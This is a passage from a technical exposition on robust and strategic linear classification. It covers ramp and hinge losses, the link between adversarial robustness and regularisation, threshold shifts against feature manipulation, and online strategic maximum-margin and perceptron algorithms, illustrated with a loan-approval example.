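minimise β||w||_* + the average ramp loss,

where the ramp loss is 1 if m ≤ 0, 1 − m if m is between 0 and 1, and 0 if m ≥ 1. In the worked example with γ* = 0.5, scaling the smallest functional margin to 1 gives ||w||_* = 2. Every ramp loss is zero, and the penalty is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, the same worst-case error as before.

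Other researchers had already used ramp losses to limit the influence of outliers. Ho-Nguyen and Wright's derivation determines the slope and the two corners of the loss and makes the penalty interpretable. However, the ramp loss is not convex, so a descent method may stop at a local minimum. Mixed-integer programming finds the global minimum, but only for a limited number of records.

In Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments, local minima disappeared once there were enough data. They smoothed the ramp loss, used a squared Euclidean penalty and started the solver from 20 random points on each of ten simulated datasets. With five features and normally distributed data of equal variance, 800 records were enough for every start to reach the same solution. With 40 features, it took 6,400 records, or 12,800 for a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails.

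They also prove that the unsmoothed problem has only one stationary point when the feature distribution looks the same in every direction from the origin, a hyperplane through the origin determines the labels, and the classifier has no offset. This point has the same direction as the true hyperplane. The proof concerns the whole population and relies heavily on symmetry, which loan data are unlikely to have.

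### Hinge loss and dual-norm regularisation

Replacing the count of errors with the hinge loss restores convexity and gives a familiar result. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let an adversary move n training points by a total distance of at most c. They prove that, for inseparable data,

worst total hinge loss = total hinge loss + c||w||_*.

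A move of length r raises a point's hinge loss by at most r||w||_*, so an adversary with a total budget of c can raise the total loss by at most c||w||_*. The adversary reaches this bound by using the whole budget to push one misclassified point further in the wrong direction, which is always possible when the data are inseparable. If every point lies well beyond its edge of the margin, the adversary has to use part of the budget before any loss appears, so the total loss rises by less than c||w||_*.

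Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues remove this condition by letting the adversary split records. If features can take any value and labels cannot change, then for separable and inseparable data alike,

worst average hinge loss = average hinge loss + β||w||_*.

The logistic loss satisfies the same identity. The adversary can approach the limit on separable data by moving a tiny share s of all applicants a distance of β/s and leaving the rest in place, so the average distance is β. As s shrinks, the distance needed to reach the edge of the corridor becomes negligible compared with β/s, and the average loss rises by almost β||w||_*. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) extends the identity to further losses, including a smoothed hinge loss.

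Robustness and regularisation are therefore equivalent for these losses. Rescaling the objective gives the soft-margin machine with C = 1/(nβ). A bank that trains on 1,000 records with C = 1 is protecting itself against an average movement of β = 0.001 per record.

This interpretation suggests ways to set the penalty. Xu and colleagues propose splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the differences to choose both the norm and the budget. They also warn against giving each of the n points its own radius of c, because that allows a total movement of nc instead of c and can make the penalty n times as large.

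The penalty depends on what the adversary may do. In *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the adversary may not move data in ways that change the scores of classifiers learned earlier. The penalty becomes the dual-norm distance from w to the nearest combination of the earlier weights, so a learner can reuse those weights without penalty. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also let the adversary change labels, with each change using a finite amount of the budget. They consider this more realistic because ordinary regularisation assumes that every recorded label is correct.

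Unlike an adversary who wants to cause errors, one who wants to raise the hinge loss can gain as much from moving one applicant in a million an enormous distance as from moving many applicants just over the line. Such extreme applicants barely affect the error rate, and many could not exist because they would have, for example, a negative number of years in a job. Limits on the features exclude these impossible applicants and keep the problem convex, but the worst case may then be smaller than the simple penalty suggests.

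### Experiments with mislabelled points

Ho-Nguyen and Wright compared the two losses on simulated data with ten features and 10,000 training points, where the sign of the first feature, x₁, determined the true label. They selected 10%, 20% or 30% of the points at random. If a selected point had a positive x₁, they changed its label to −1 and replaced x₁ with 2x₁ + 1, which moved the point further onto the wrong side. This altered about 5%, 10% or 15% of the data.

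On 100,000 unaltered test points, the hinge-loss classifier's error rose sharply as the share of altered points grew, while the ramp-loss classifier's error was much more stable. The ramp-loss classifier also had an equal or higher conditional value-at-risk at every level, and its advantage grew with the number of altered points. The pattern held for all three distributions tested.

For example, an altered point that had x₁ = 3 now has x₁ = 7 and label −1. Under the correct classifier, with w = (1, 0, …, 0), its hinge loss is 8 and its ramp loss is 1. If the point were twice as far from the decision boundary, at x₁ = 14, its hinge loss would be 15 and its ramp loss would still be 1.

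The experiment is a hard test for the hinge loss, because all the wrong labels are on one side and far from the boundary. Both methods also used the same penalty coefficient, so tuning each separately might have narrowed the gap. Ho-Nguyen and Wright argue informally that on symmetric data with randomly flipped labels, the ramp-loss solution keeps the correct direction as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

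### When a surrogate loss misjudges robust error

A learner minimises a surrogate loss in place of the error rate because the surrogate is easier to handle. A surrogate can rank two hyperplanes wrongly, as the hinge loss does for the five borrowers when the mislabelled one is included. With β = 0.10 and each line scaled as favourably as possible, the worst average hinge loss is 0.28 for the line at 9.5 and 0.38 for the line at 7.5. Yet the line at 9.5 has the higher worst-case error, 28.3% against 25.7%. The hinge loss is higher for the line at 7.5 because it grows with that line's distance from the mislabelled record, which the error rate counts as a single mistake at any distance.

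Le and colleagues prove that, for the hinge loss, the logistic loss and its usual multiclass generalisation, cross-entropy, and for every positive budget, there are data and two classifiers for which worst-case loss and worst-case error disagree almost totally. One classifier has a worst-case error of zero, while the other has a worst-case error as close to 100% as desired but a lower worst-case loss. The result also holds for fixed-radius attacks.

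This proof also uses arbitrary classifiers, but for linear classifiers without an attack, the paper cites a 2012 result by Ben-David and colleagues. It shows that minimising a convex surrogate can produce an error close to 100% even when another linear classifier has an error close to zero.

Le and colleagues also looked for disagreements among trained image classifiers, comparing one network with eight others on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On the full test set, one of the eight had higher accuracy under attack but also higher cross-entropy than the reference network, for all three kinds of budget they tested. For each of the eight pairs, they found a photograph that the network with the lower worst-case cross-entropy got wrong and the other got right. With ten classes, this can happen without any attack. A network that gives the correct class a probability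 of 0.44 and a wrong class 0.45 is wrong with a loss of 0.82, while one that gives the correct class 0.30 and every other class less is right with a loss of 1.20.

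## What self-interested agents do to the margin

Applicants who change their own features all move towards approval and stop as soon as they reach it, whereas an adversary moves points in both directions. A learner who knows how far applicants are willing to move can often undo the effect by raising the threshold, but this does not work against an adversary.

### The best response

In Shen and colleagues' model, the learner publishes w and b, and each agent then chooses which features x' to report in place of its true features x. The agent's payoff is the predicted label, +1 or −1, minus c||x' − x||. Changing the label from −1 to +1 raises the payoff by 2 before subtracting this term, so no agent moves further than τ = 2/c, called the manipulation budget.

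An agent whose score is zero or more already has approval and stays put. An agent with a negative score is −(w·x + b)/||w||_* away from the boundary. If that distance exceeds τ, approval costs more than it is worth, and the agent again stays put. Otherwise the agent moves to

x' = x − ((w·x + b)/||w||_*) v(w),

which lies exactly on the boundary. Going further would cost more and gain nothing. Shen and colleagues assume that an agent for whom the move costs exactly 2 makes it.

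Suppose that moving costs 4/3 per unit of Euclidean distance, so τ is 1.5, and that the bank publishes its original rule, with w = (3, 4) and b = −24. The defaulter at (2, 3) is 1.2 from the line, so they report (2.72, 3.96) at a cost of 1.6 and get the loan. The defaulter at (3, 1) is 2.2 away, which is too far to move, and is still refused. The norm also affects who can reach the line. If applicants would move at most 1 unit, the defaulter at (2, 3) would move under ℓ∞ distance, where the line is 0.86 away, but not under ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance, where it is 1.5 or 1.2 away.

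### The strategic margin

An agent ends up with approval exactly when (w·x + b)/||w||_* is at least −τ. The signed margin after everyone has moved is therefore

y[(w·x + b)/||w||_* + τ].

Strategic behavior changes an agent's margin by τ, upward for label +1 and downward for label −1. Under the bank's rule with τ = 1.5, the margins of the two borrowers who repaid rise from 2.4 and 2 to 3.9 and 3.5, while those of the defaulters fall from 1.2 and 2.2 to −0.3 and 0.7. An adversary with an attack radius of 1.5 would lower the defaulters' margins by the same amount, but would also cut the margins of the borrowers who repaid to 0.9 and 0.5.

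An attack brings the two classes closer together, but self-interested moves have the same effect on decisions as adding τ||w||_* to everyone's score, which shifts the gap between the classes without changing its width.

### Raising the threshold

The learner can cancel this shift by publishing b − τ||w||_* in place of b. The strategic margin of this stricter rule equals the original rule's geometric margin on the true features, y(w·x + b)/||w||_*. Any rule that classifies the true features correctly therefore has a stricter version that classifies everyone correctly after they move. This works for any γ* above zero, whereas the learner can resist an adversary with attack radius ε only if γ* exceeds ε. Shen and colleagues credit the adjustment to Ahmadi and colleagues (2021).

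The data need not be separable, because the stricter rule gives each person the same decision that the original rule would have given on their true features. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove this for a related kind of cost function in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*. So if a linear rule is the most accurate one when people don't change their features, its shifted version is the most accurate linear rule when they do.

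For the bank, the shift is 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 points, which raises the threshold from 24 to 31.5. The defaulter at (2, 3) is now 2.7 from the line and does not move. The borrowers who repaid still pass, with 4.5 and 2.5 points to spare.

The learner has to know the agents' budget τ to shift the threshold correctly. If it uses the wrong budget, the effective boundary is off by the error in τ. The maximum-margin classifier still classifies every agent correctly if this error is smaller than γ*, and no other hyperplane tolerates so large an error in both directions.

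*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) cites a result that strategic behaviour leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged. The threshold shift explains this for linear rules. The paper also states that movement can only lower the accuracy of any given classifier, which is false for classifiers that are too strict. Suppose τ is 2.2 and the bank raises its threshold by 11 points, to 35. The borrower at (6, 4), who repaid, now scores −1. If nobody moved, the bank would wrongly refuse them. But they can move the 0.2 needed to reach the line, so they get the loan, and accuracy on the four borrowers rises from 75% to 100%.

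### Truthful agents

In that example the bank makes the right decision, but only because a reliable borrower misreports. An agent is truthful if their best response to the published classifier is to report their true features. When the learner raises the threshold by τ||w||_*, the agents who move are those who originally had 0 ≤ (w·x + b)/||w||_* < τ. If the original rule was correct, they all have label +1. The stricter threshold stops undeserving agents from moving, but it can force deserving ones to move.

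Shen and colleagues illustrate this with six agents. Those at (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) have label +1, and those at (−1, −1) and (1, −1) have label −1. Distance is Euclidean and c = 4, so τ is 1/2. The maximum-margin classifier has w = (0, 1) and b = 0, with γ* = 1. After the shift, the published rule approves anyone with x₂ ≥ 0.5. The +1 agents already qualify and the −1 agents are 1.5 away, so everyone is truthful.

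The weights (1, 2) with b = 0 also classify all six correctly. But after the shift, the published rule requires x₁ + 2x₂ to be at least √5/2, or about 1.12. The agent at (−1, 1) has a score of only 1, so they move about 0.05 to get the approval they deserve.

The direction (1, 2) is only part of the problem, because a different threshold would leave everyone truthful. If the learner published x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1, the agent at (−1, 1) would qualify without moving, and the nearest −1 agent, at (1, −1), would be 2/√5, or about 0.89, from the line, which is beyond their budget. The maximum-margin direction is still better because, with a well-chosen threshold, it keeps everyone truthful for any τ below 2, while (1, 2) does so only for τ below about 0.89.

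### How large a margin truthfulness requires

When γ* is below τ, the maximum-margin classifier with its threshold raised by the full τ||w||_* either misclassifies some agent or makes some agent move, because the nearest +1 agents fall short by τ − γ*. Shen and colleagues remark that this is true of every classifier, but another example in the same paper is a counterexample.

In that example, the agents at (0, 1) and (−2, 1) have label +1 and the agent at (−2, −1) has label −1. Distance is Euclidean, γ* = 1 and c = √2, so τ = √2 ≈ 1.41. The table shows what happens if the learner approves everyone with x₂ ≥ t.

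| Threshold t | The +1 agents, at x₂ = 1 | The −1 agent, at x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approved without moving | Moves 1 and gets approval |
| 0.7 | Approved without moving | Refused, 1.7 away |
| 1 | Approved without moving | Refused, 2 away |
| 1.41 (the full shift) | Move 0.41 and get approval | Refused, 2.41 away |
| 2.5 | Refused, 1.5 away | Refused, 3.5 away |

Any t above 0.414 and at most 1 gives correct decisions with no movement, although γ* is smaller than τ. The remark has not been corrected, as the paper's listing shows no revision since Shen and colleagues submitted it in March 2024. The paper's theorems about learning do not rely on the remark, because they concern algorithms that always use the full shift.

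The correct condition comes from the gap between the classes. For everyone to be truthful and correctly classified, every +1 agent must already qualify, and every −1 agent must be more than τ from the boundary. Some threshold achieves both exactly when the gap between the classes, measured along w, is more than τ. The largest gap that any hyperplane offers is 2γ*, so the condition is

2γ* > τ.

An adversary with the same reach would extend the convex hulls of both classes, so separating them would require 2γ* > 2τ. With self-interested agents, only the hull of the −1 agents grows, because the +1 agents must be classified as +1 without moving.

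If the condition holds, a natural choice is to raise the maximum-margin threshold by half the usual amount, τ||w||_*/2. The nearest +1 agent then qualifies with γ* − τ/2 to spare, and the nearest −1 agent cannot reach the threshold, falling short by the same amount. In the example, the threshold is 0.71 and the gap on each side is 0.29. The half shift protects less against underestimating the budget, because the −1 agent stays out only if the true budget is below 1.71, compared with 2.41 under the full shift.

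### Unequal budgets

The threshold shift relies on everyone having the same budget. Suppose instead that budgets range from τ_min to τ_max, and the learner does not know who has which. Let T be the distance between the published boundary and the maximum-margin boundary, on the approval side. In the worst case, the nearest −1 agent has the largest budget, so refusing them requires T > τ_max − γ*. The nearest +1 agent may have the smallest budget, so approving them requires T ≤ τ_min + γ*. Both are possible exactly when

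2γ* > τ_max − τ_min.

No other direction does better, because none has a wider gap. With equal budgets, the condition is again that γ* exceeds zero. If some agents cannot move, τ_min is zero and the condition becomes the one for truthfulness, because deserving agents who cannot move must qualify as they are.

For the four borrowers under Euclidean distance, 2γ* is 3.54. If budgets range from 0.5 to 2, any threshold T above 0.23 and up to 2.27 gives correct decisions. If budgets range from 0 to 4, no T works, and the bank risks refusing a reliable borrower who cannot move or approving a defaulter who can move a long way. Lowering T reduces the first risk but increases the second.

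If the learner knows the range of budgets within each class, the relevant difference is the largest budget among the −1 agents minus the smallest among the +1 agents. This difference is negative when the +1 agents have much larger budgets, and a linear rule can then sometimes classify everyone correctly even though no hyperplane separates their true features. If the −1 agents have larger budgets, even a wide gap between the classes may not be enough for a linear rule to classify everyone correctly.

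Even correct decisions can cost some people more than others. Shen et al. cite 2019 papers by Hu et al. and Milli et al. on the social effects of strategic behaviour. Hikri and Rosenfeld use Milli et al.'s measure of social burden, the average cost +1 agents would have to incur to be approved. Since c = 2/τ, an agent with a quarter of another's budget incurs four times the cost to move the same distance. With T = 2, a borrower on the edge of the +1 class must move 0.23, which costs 0.93 with a budget of 0.5 and 0.23 with a budget of 2.

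With budgets between 0.5 and 2, the bank can avoid this burden. Any T above 0.23 and up to 1.77 keeps out the defaulters and lets in the borrowers who would repay, none of whom has to move. A learner who automatically raises the threshold by the largest budget would impose an unequal burden without improving accuracy on these data.

### The strategic hinge loss

Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, credit Levanon and Rosenfeld with the strategic hinge loss, which lets a learner train a linear classifier without computing each agent's response. With a common budget, the strategic margin gives it the form

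max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b + τ||w||_*)}.

For an agent with label −1, the new term adds τ||w||_* inside the maximum, as in the adversarial hinge loss, and the loss is convex. For an agent with label +1, it subtracts τ||w||_*, which can make the loss nonconvex. For example, with a single feature, a +1 agent at x = 0, b = 0 and τ = 1, the weights 1 and −1 both give a loss of 0, but their average, 0, gives a loss of 1, which is impossible for a convex function.

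If all agents have the same budget and the offset is free, substituting b' = b + τ||w||_* removes the difficulty, because it turns the strategic hinge loss into the ordinary hinge loss in w and b', which is convex. The substitution leaves w unchanged, so it does not affect a penalty on ||w||_*. The learner can therefore train an ordinary soft-margin machine on true features and raise its threshold afterwards. The difficulty remains if the offset is fixed at zero, as in many simplified models, because the learner then has no threshold to adjust.

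Unequal budgets can also make the loss non-convex in a way that shifting the offset cannot fix. If each training agent's budget is known, the learner can absorb a common amount t into the offset, leaving each budget minus t. The loss is still convex if every +1 agent's budget is at most t and every −1 agent's budget is at least t. Adversaries satisfy this with t = 0, because they move +1 points towards refusal, which amounts to a negative budget. No t works when some deserving (+1) agents have larger budgets than some undeserving (−1) agents. Moves by those deserving agents help the classifier, so the most favourable case for accuracy is harder to optimise.

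### One-sided costs and real improvement

Shrivastava and colleagues replace the norm with a cost of α_j per unit increase in feature j, with no cost for decreases, and give approval a value of β. They require non-negative weights because, if a weight were negative, agents could raise their score without limit by lowering that feature at no cost.

As under weighted ℓ1 distance, an agent's best response is to change only the feature with the largest ratio w_j/α_j. An agent moves if they are at most β times that ratio short of the threshold, so the learner raises the threshold by that amount. If savings cost 1 per unit to raise, years cost 2, and approval is worth 2, the bank's applicants raise their savings and can gain up to 6 points. The defaulter at (2, 3) is exactly 6 points short and moves to (4, 3).

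Shrivastava and colleagues also drop the assumption that moving leaves the true label unchanged. For example, taking a course may improve an applicant's ability to do a job as well as their application. In their model, a function η(x) gives the probability that someone with features x has label +1. After a person moves, the probability that their label is +1 is the value of η at their new features. They assume that η depends on x only through a weighted sum with non-negative weights and never falls as that sum rises.

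This model treats every correlation in the original data as causal. In the school admissions example of Hardt and colleagues, it would imply that buying books that nobody reads makes the child a better pupil. The model therefore suits features such as skills or completed training better than features that only correlate with ability.

For a single feature with η strictly increasing, Shrivastava and colleagues state that the best threshold under real improvement lies between the best threshold when nobody moves and the best when people move but their labels stay fixed. The lower limit holds because, with any threshold below it, even people who move up to the threshold are more likely than not to have label −1. The upper limit can fail. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each applicant can raise their score by up to 0.2. The chance of repaying equals the score up to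 0.5, then rises in straight lines to 0.6 at a score of 0.75, 0.99 at 0.8 and 1 at 1. With fixed labels, the best threshold is 0.7. Under real improvement, that threshold gives an error of 24%, while a threshold of 0.8 gives 18% because almost all applicants who raise their scores to 0.8 repay.

Before publishing a rule, the learner cannot observe how people will turn out after responding to it. If the learner could look up η, the number of examples needed would grow only linearly with the number of features. Shrivastava and colleagues give a practical algorithm that estimates η from the original data, and they bound the resulting error. They also show that the best classifier for fixed labels approximates the improvement-aware one better than a classifier that ignores movement does.

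### Ambiguous classifiers

So far the agents have known the classifier exactly. Hikri and Rosenfeld let the learner publish a set of possible classifiers that must include the real one. Agents are cautious and move only if they can reach a point that every classifier in the set classifies as positive. Adding a classifier to the set can only shrink the region where all of them agree on a positive label, so it discourages movement and raises the social burden, which now measures the cost of being classified as positive by every classifier in the set.

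If agents are uncertain only about the threshold, the effect is limited. Whatever range of thresholds the learner announces, an agent is approved if they already pass the real threshold or can reach the strictest one in the range. Both conditions depend on the same score, so the outcome is still a single cut-off on that score. If the strictest threshold is at least τ||w||_* above the real one, nobody who fails the real threshold gains by moving, unless they are exactly at the limit. But some agents who already pass will still move, because they do not know that they pass.

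Uncertainty about the weights can even make correct decisions possible when no line separates the classes. Suppose the only +1 agent is at (0, 0), the −1 agents are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and τ is 1 under Euclidean distance. No line separates the classes here because the +1 agent lies between the other two. The real rule is x₂ ≥ 1, and if it is the only one published, all three agents move up by 1 and get approval. Now suppose the learner says that the rule may instead be x₂ ≥ 1 + x₁ or x₂ ≥ 1 − x₁. The points that satisfy all three rules form a wedge with its tip at (0, 1). The +1 agent can reach the tip, but the others are 2.12 from the wedge and stay where they are, so all three decisions are correct.

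This goes beyond what any linear classifier can do when agents stay put or know the rule. It relies on agents ignoring how likely each rule is and planning for the worst one. If the agent at (2, 0) guessed the real rule was x₂ ≥ 1, they could still get approval by moving a distance of 1. Hikri and Rosenfeld let a regulator limit the set, and conclude that an intermediate amount of ambiguity gives the best outcomes. Allowing the learner more ambiguity need not increase the burden, because the learner may respond by choosing a different classifier.

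### Nonlinear classifiers

For a nonlinear score h, the best response usually has no formula. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, approximate it by searching for the lowest-cost move that makes h non-negative and has a cost below 2. Their method adds a weighted term for each constraint to the cost, then alternates between adjusting the move to lower this total and adjusting the weights to enforce the constraints. If the result still breaks a constraint, the agent does not move.

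The search may stop at a move that is only locally optimal, even when the score and the cost are both convex. Geary and colleagues say that convexity of both guarantees the best response, but with the convex score x² − 1, an agent at 0.5 does best by moving to 1, and −1 is also a local optimum. A concave score instead avoids the problem, because the approved points then form a convex set.

They tested the method on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting financial distress. A small neural network trained in the ordinary way classified 73.6% of people correctly when nobody moved, but only 50.0% when people responded as the method predicted. Training on the predicted responses raised accuracy to 54.3% when people responded this way, but lowered it to 62.5% when nobody moved. It also increased the share of people who changed the classifier's decision about them by moving, from 61%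 to 70%. Geary and colleagues warn that robust training can produce a classifier that refuses people who would otherwise have reported truthfully, so that they must either move or be wrongly refused.

In that experiment, each training step treats the agents' moves as fixed. Geary and colleagues (2026) also calculate how the moves change with the classifier's parameters, and report better accuracy after the agents respond.

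A more basic problem is that strategic movement can make some nonlinear classifiers impossible to learn. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single feature. When nobody moves, the set of classifiers in this example has a VC dimension of 1, so it is easy to learn. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way.) If every point can move a fixed distance, the VC dimension becomes infinite, and no number of examples is enough to guarantee a low error.

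A simpler version with n points shows how this happens. For each subset S of the numbers 1 to n, one classifier approves only the points i + s for i in S, where s is a small decimal unique to S. No two classifiers approve the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. If agents can move up to 1/3, an agent at i + 1/3 can reach i + s, so it gets approved exactly when i is in S. The classifiers can now label the n points i + 1/3 in every possible way.

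Linear classifiers with a common norm cost avoid this problem, because the agents' moves turn each linear rule into another linear rule with a lower threshold. Filmus and colleagues prove much more generally that the number of examples needed stays finite if a fixed formula with finitely many adjustable numbers describes the classifiers, another describes the possible moves, and both use only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This result covers neural networks with common activation functions and costs based on any ℓp distance, but it does not make the best responses easier to compute.

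## Learning the maximum-margin classifier from manipulated features

Once the bank has good weights, it can cancel the applicants' moves by raising the threshold by τ||w||_*, but it normally needs true features to find those weights. A bank that publishes its rule sees only reported features, which depend on the rule in force when each applicant applied.

Shen and colleagues treat this as an online problem, in which agents arrive one at a time and each round has four steps:

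1. The learner publishes a classifier.
2. An agent with true features x reports features r, its best response to that classifier.
3. The learner predicts the agent's label from r.
4. The true label y becomes known, and the learner may change the classifier before the next agent arrives.

The learner knows the distance norm and the budget τ. It keeps weights w and an offset b as its current estimate of the benchmark (w*, b*), and publishes the stricter rule that approves anyone with w·r + b ≥ τ||w||_*. Shen and colleagues count the learner's mistakes and the agents' manipulations, and measure how close (w, b) comes to (w*, b*).

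### Why the ordinary perceptron can cycle

*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one feature. Two defaulters have the values −1 and 0.5, a reliable borrower has the value 1, and τ is 0.5. A published threshold of 1.2 would classify all three correctly, because the reliable borrower would move up to it and the defaulters could not reach it.

The ordinary perceptron, with an offset, never finds such a threshold. After a mistake on the defaulter at −1, it approves anyone with a value of at least 1. The defaulter at 0.5 moves to 1 and gets the loan. The perceptron subtracts this report from its weights, which leaves w = 0 and b = −2, so it refuses everyone. It then wrongly refuses the reliable borrower at 1, adds that report, and returns to the threshold of 1. If these two applicants keep alternating, the cycle never ends, because the perceptron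 receives the same report, 1, with both labels.

The bank could collect truthful reports by refusing everyone for a while, but Ahmadi and colleagues assume that agents can arrive in any order, so the early ones may not resemble the later ones.

### Proxy points

The learner can partly undo a move because it knows which direction agents move in and where they stop. The agents who move are those whose signed distance from the unshifted hyperplane, (w·x + b)/||w||_*, is at least 0 and below τ, and they stop on the published boundary, where that distance is exactly τ. No report therefore falls strictly between 0 and τ, and an agent who reports a point at exactly τ has probably moved, though the learner doesn't know how far.

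The learner replaces each report with a proxy point s. If the report lies on the published boundary and the label turns out to be −1, the learner moves it back by the whole budget:

s = r − τv(w).

In every other case, s = r.

Suppose the bank's current estimate is w = (3, 4) and b = −16, with τ = 1.5 under Euclidean distance. The published rule approves anyone for whom 3 × savings + 4 × years is at least 23.5. The defaulter at (2, 3) has a total of 18, so they move a distance of 1.1, to (2.66, 3.88), and get the loan. When they default, the bank moves the report back by 1.5, to (1.76, 2.68). This proxy is 0.4 away from the true features, because the bank assumed the largest possible move.

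In general, the proxy is s = x + yαv(w) for some α between 0 and τ. Under the current weights, a proxy may score too low for a −1 agent or too high for a +1 agent, but neither error moves the point towards the other class. Shen and colleagues also show that whenever the published rule misclassifies an agent's report, the unshifted rule fails on the proxy, meaning y(w·s + b) ≤ 0. The learner can therefore use proxies as ordinary training data.

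### When proxies stay separable

Scale the benchmark so that ||w*||_* = 1. Its functional margin on a proxy is

y(w*·s + b*) = y(w*·x + b*) + α w*·v(w).

The first term on the right is at least γ*. If w*·v(w) ≥ 0, the second term cannot reduce it, so the benchmark separates the proxies with a margin of at least γ*. This condition means the moves agents make under the current classifier do not lower their benchmark score. If the condition fails, the correction can move a proxy across the benchmark hyperplane, and separability is no longer guaranteed.

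Under Euclidean distance, v(w) points the same way as w, so the condition holds when the angle between w and w* is at most 90 degrees. Under other norms, the condition can fail even when the angle is that small. For example, under ℓ∞ distance with w = (2, 1) and w* proportional to (3, −4), the angle is below 90 degrees because the inner product of w and (3, −4) is 6 − 4 = 2. But agents move along v(w) = (1, 1), whose inner product with (3, −4) is 3 − 4 = −1, so each move lowers the benchmark score.

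### Re-solving the maximum-margin problem

In each round, Shen and colleagues' strategic maximum-margin algorithm finds the maximum-margin classifier for all the proxies so far and publishes it with the raised threshold.

The learner starts with w = 0, when nobody can gain by moving and everyone reports truthfully. It approves everyone until an agent with label −1 appears. If that is the first agent, it then refuses everyone until an agent with label +1 appears. This gives it at least one true point from each class, with at most two mistakes.

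The separability condition then holds in every round. Let γ_t be the margin on the proxies at round t, and let x+ and x− be the closest points of their convex hulls, which are 2γ_t apart. When the norm and its dual are strictly convex, agents move in the direction from x− to x+, so v(w_t) = (x+ − x−)/(2γ_t). The benchmark scores at least γ* at x+ and at most −γ* at x−. Therefore

w*·v(w_t) ≥ 2γ*/(2γ_t) = γ*/γ_t > 0.

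The next proxy is then also on the correct side of the benchmark, at least γ* away from it, and the same argument applies to the following round. The proof covers ℓp distance for p between 1 and infinity, but not ℓ1 or ℓ∞.

The bound on mistakes comes from watching γ_t shrink. A new proxy can never increase γ_t, and γ_t never falls below γ*, because the benchmark always separates the proxies with that margin. Suppose the learner wrongly refuses a +1 agent. The agent's proxy has a score of zero or less, while x+ has a score of γ_t. The +1 hull now contains the whole segment from x+ to the proxy, and some point on that segment is closer to x− than x+ was. The distance between the hulls falls, and Shen and colleagues show that each mistake multiplies γ_t by at most a fixed κ below 1. After k mistakes γ_t is at most γ₁κ^k, so

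k ≤ ln(γ₁/γ*)/ln(1/κ).

For Euclidean distance, κ² is at most the larger of 1/2 and 1 − γ*²/(4B²), where B is τ plus half the width of the wider class. (The width is the largest distance between two points of the class.)

Bounding the number of manipulations requires the stronger assumption that γ* > τ. A −1 agent who moves gets approved, which is a mistake, so the bound on mistakes already covers this case. A +1 agent who moves has a proxy at distance exactly τ from the unshifted hyperplane. Under the assumption, τ is less than γ_t, so the proxy again shrinks the margin by at least a fixed proportion, which can happen only finitely often.

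After the last manipulation, every report is truthful. If agents are drawn independently from one distribution, their reports eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible feature vector, and the classifier converges to the benchmark. The distorted proxies from early rounds do not prevent this, because the benchmark also separates them with margin γ*. Shen and colleagues do not give a convergence rate.

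### One gradient step per round

The maximum-margin problem grows with every proxy, so for Euclidean distance Shen and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation, taking a single gradient step per round. It keeps a vector z and finds the +1 proxy with the smallest z·s and the −1 proxy with the largest. It adds a multiple of their difference to z, then shortens z to length 1 if it is longer. The published weights are an average of all the vectors z so far, and the offset places the unshifted boundary halfway between the classes.

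Each difference has a component of at least 2γ* along w*, so z never turns more than 90 degrees away from w*, and the proxies stay separable. With step sizes of 1/√t, this version also makes finitely many mistakes for any positive γ*. If γ* > τ, agents manipulate their features only finitely many times, and the classifier converges to the benchmark when the draws are independent. Unlike the full algorithm, this version has no explicit bound on the number of mistakes or manipulations.

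### The strategic perceptron

Ahmadi and colleagues' strategic perceptron changes its weights only after a mistake, when it adds ys to w. For Euclidean distance and a benchmark that passes through the origin, Novikoff's argument still works on the proxies. None is longer than D + τ, where D is the length of the longest true feature vector, so the perceptron makes at most (D + τ)²/γ*² mistakes. Shen and colleagues' more general proof gives

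((D + τ)² + 1)/γ*²,

where the extra 1 comes from a constant feature that the zero-offset version does not need.

Either algorithm can have the better bound. When γ* = 1, τ = 0.5 and D = 10, the perceptron's bound is 111 mistakes. If each class is at most 0.4 wide, the strategic maximum-margin algorithm makes at most one mistake after its start-up phase. If each class is 6 wide, its bound rises to 195.

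An unknown offset is harder to handle when agents manipulate their features. The usual approach adds a constant feature and treats the offset as part of w, but agents cannot change that feature, so a small angle between (w, b) and (w*, b*) no longer ensures that w*·w ≥ 0. Ahmadi and colleagues instead collect one truthful point from each class and try a series of origins along the segment between them, moving to the next whenever the number of mistakes exceeds the bound. This method requires knowing γ* and makes at most 16D(2D + τ)²/γ*³ mistakes. They left open whether the exponent of γ* could be reduced to 2.

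Shen and colleagues partly answer this by updating the offset directly. For Euclidean distance, they prove a bound of

(1 + b*²)((D + τ)² + 1)/(γ* − τ)²,

which does not require the learner to know γ* but does require γ* > τ. A similar bound holds for other norms.

If the learner also knows that no benchmark weight is negative, as when more savings and more years always help, it can set any negative weight to zero after each update. Agents then never lower a feature, so w*·v(w) ≥ 0. The bound then has γ* in place of γ* − τ, and it holds for every ℓp distance, including ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

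The table gives the conditions under which Shen and colleagues prove each guarantee, assuming separable, bounded features. Convergence also assumes independent draws.

| Algorithm | Distance norm | Finite mistakes | Finite manipulations | Convergence to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic maximum margin | strictly convex, with strictly convex dual | γ* > 0 | γ* > τ | γ* > τ |
| Gradient version | ℓ2 | γ* > 0 | γ* > τ | γ* > τ |
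| Perceptron, free offset | any | γ* > τ | can fail | can fail |
| Perceptron, zero offset | ℓ2 | γ* > 0 and b* = 0 | can fail | can fail |
| Perceptron, non-negative weights | any ℓp | γ* > 0 and w* ≥ 0 | can fail | can fail |

### How the algorithms fail

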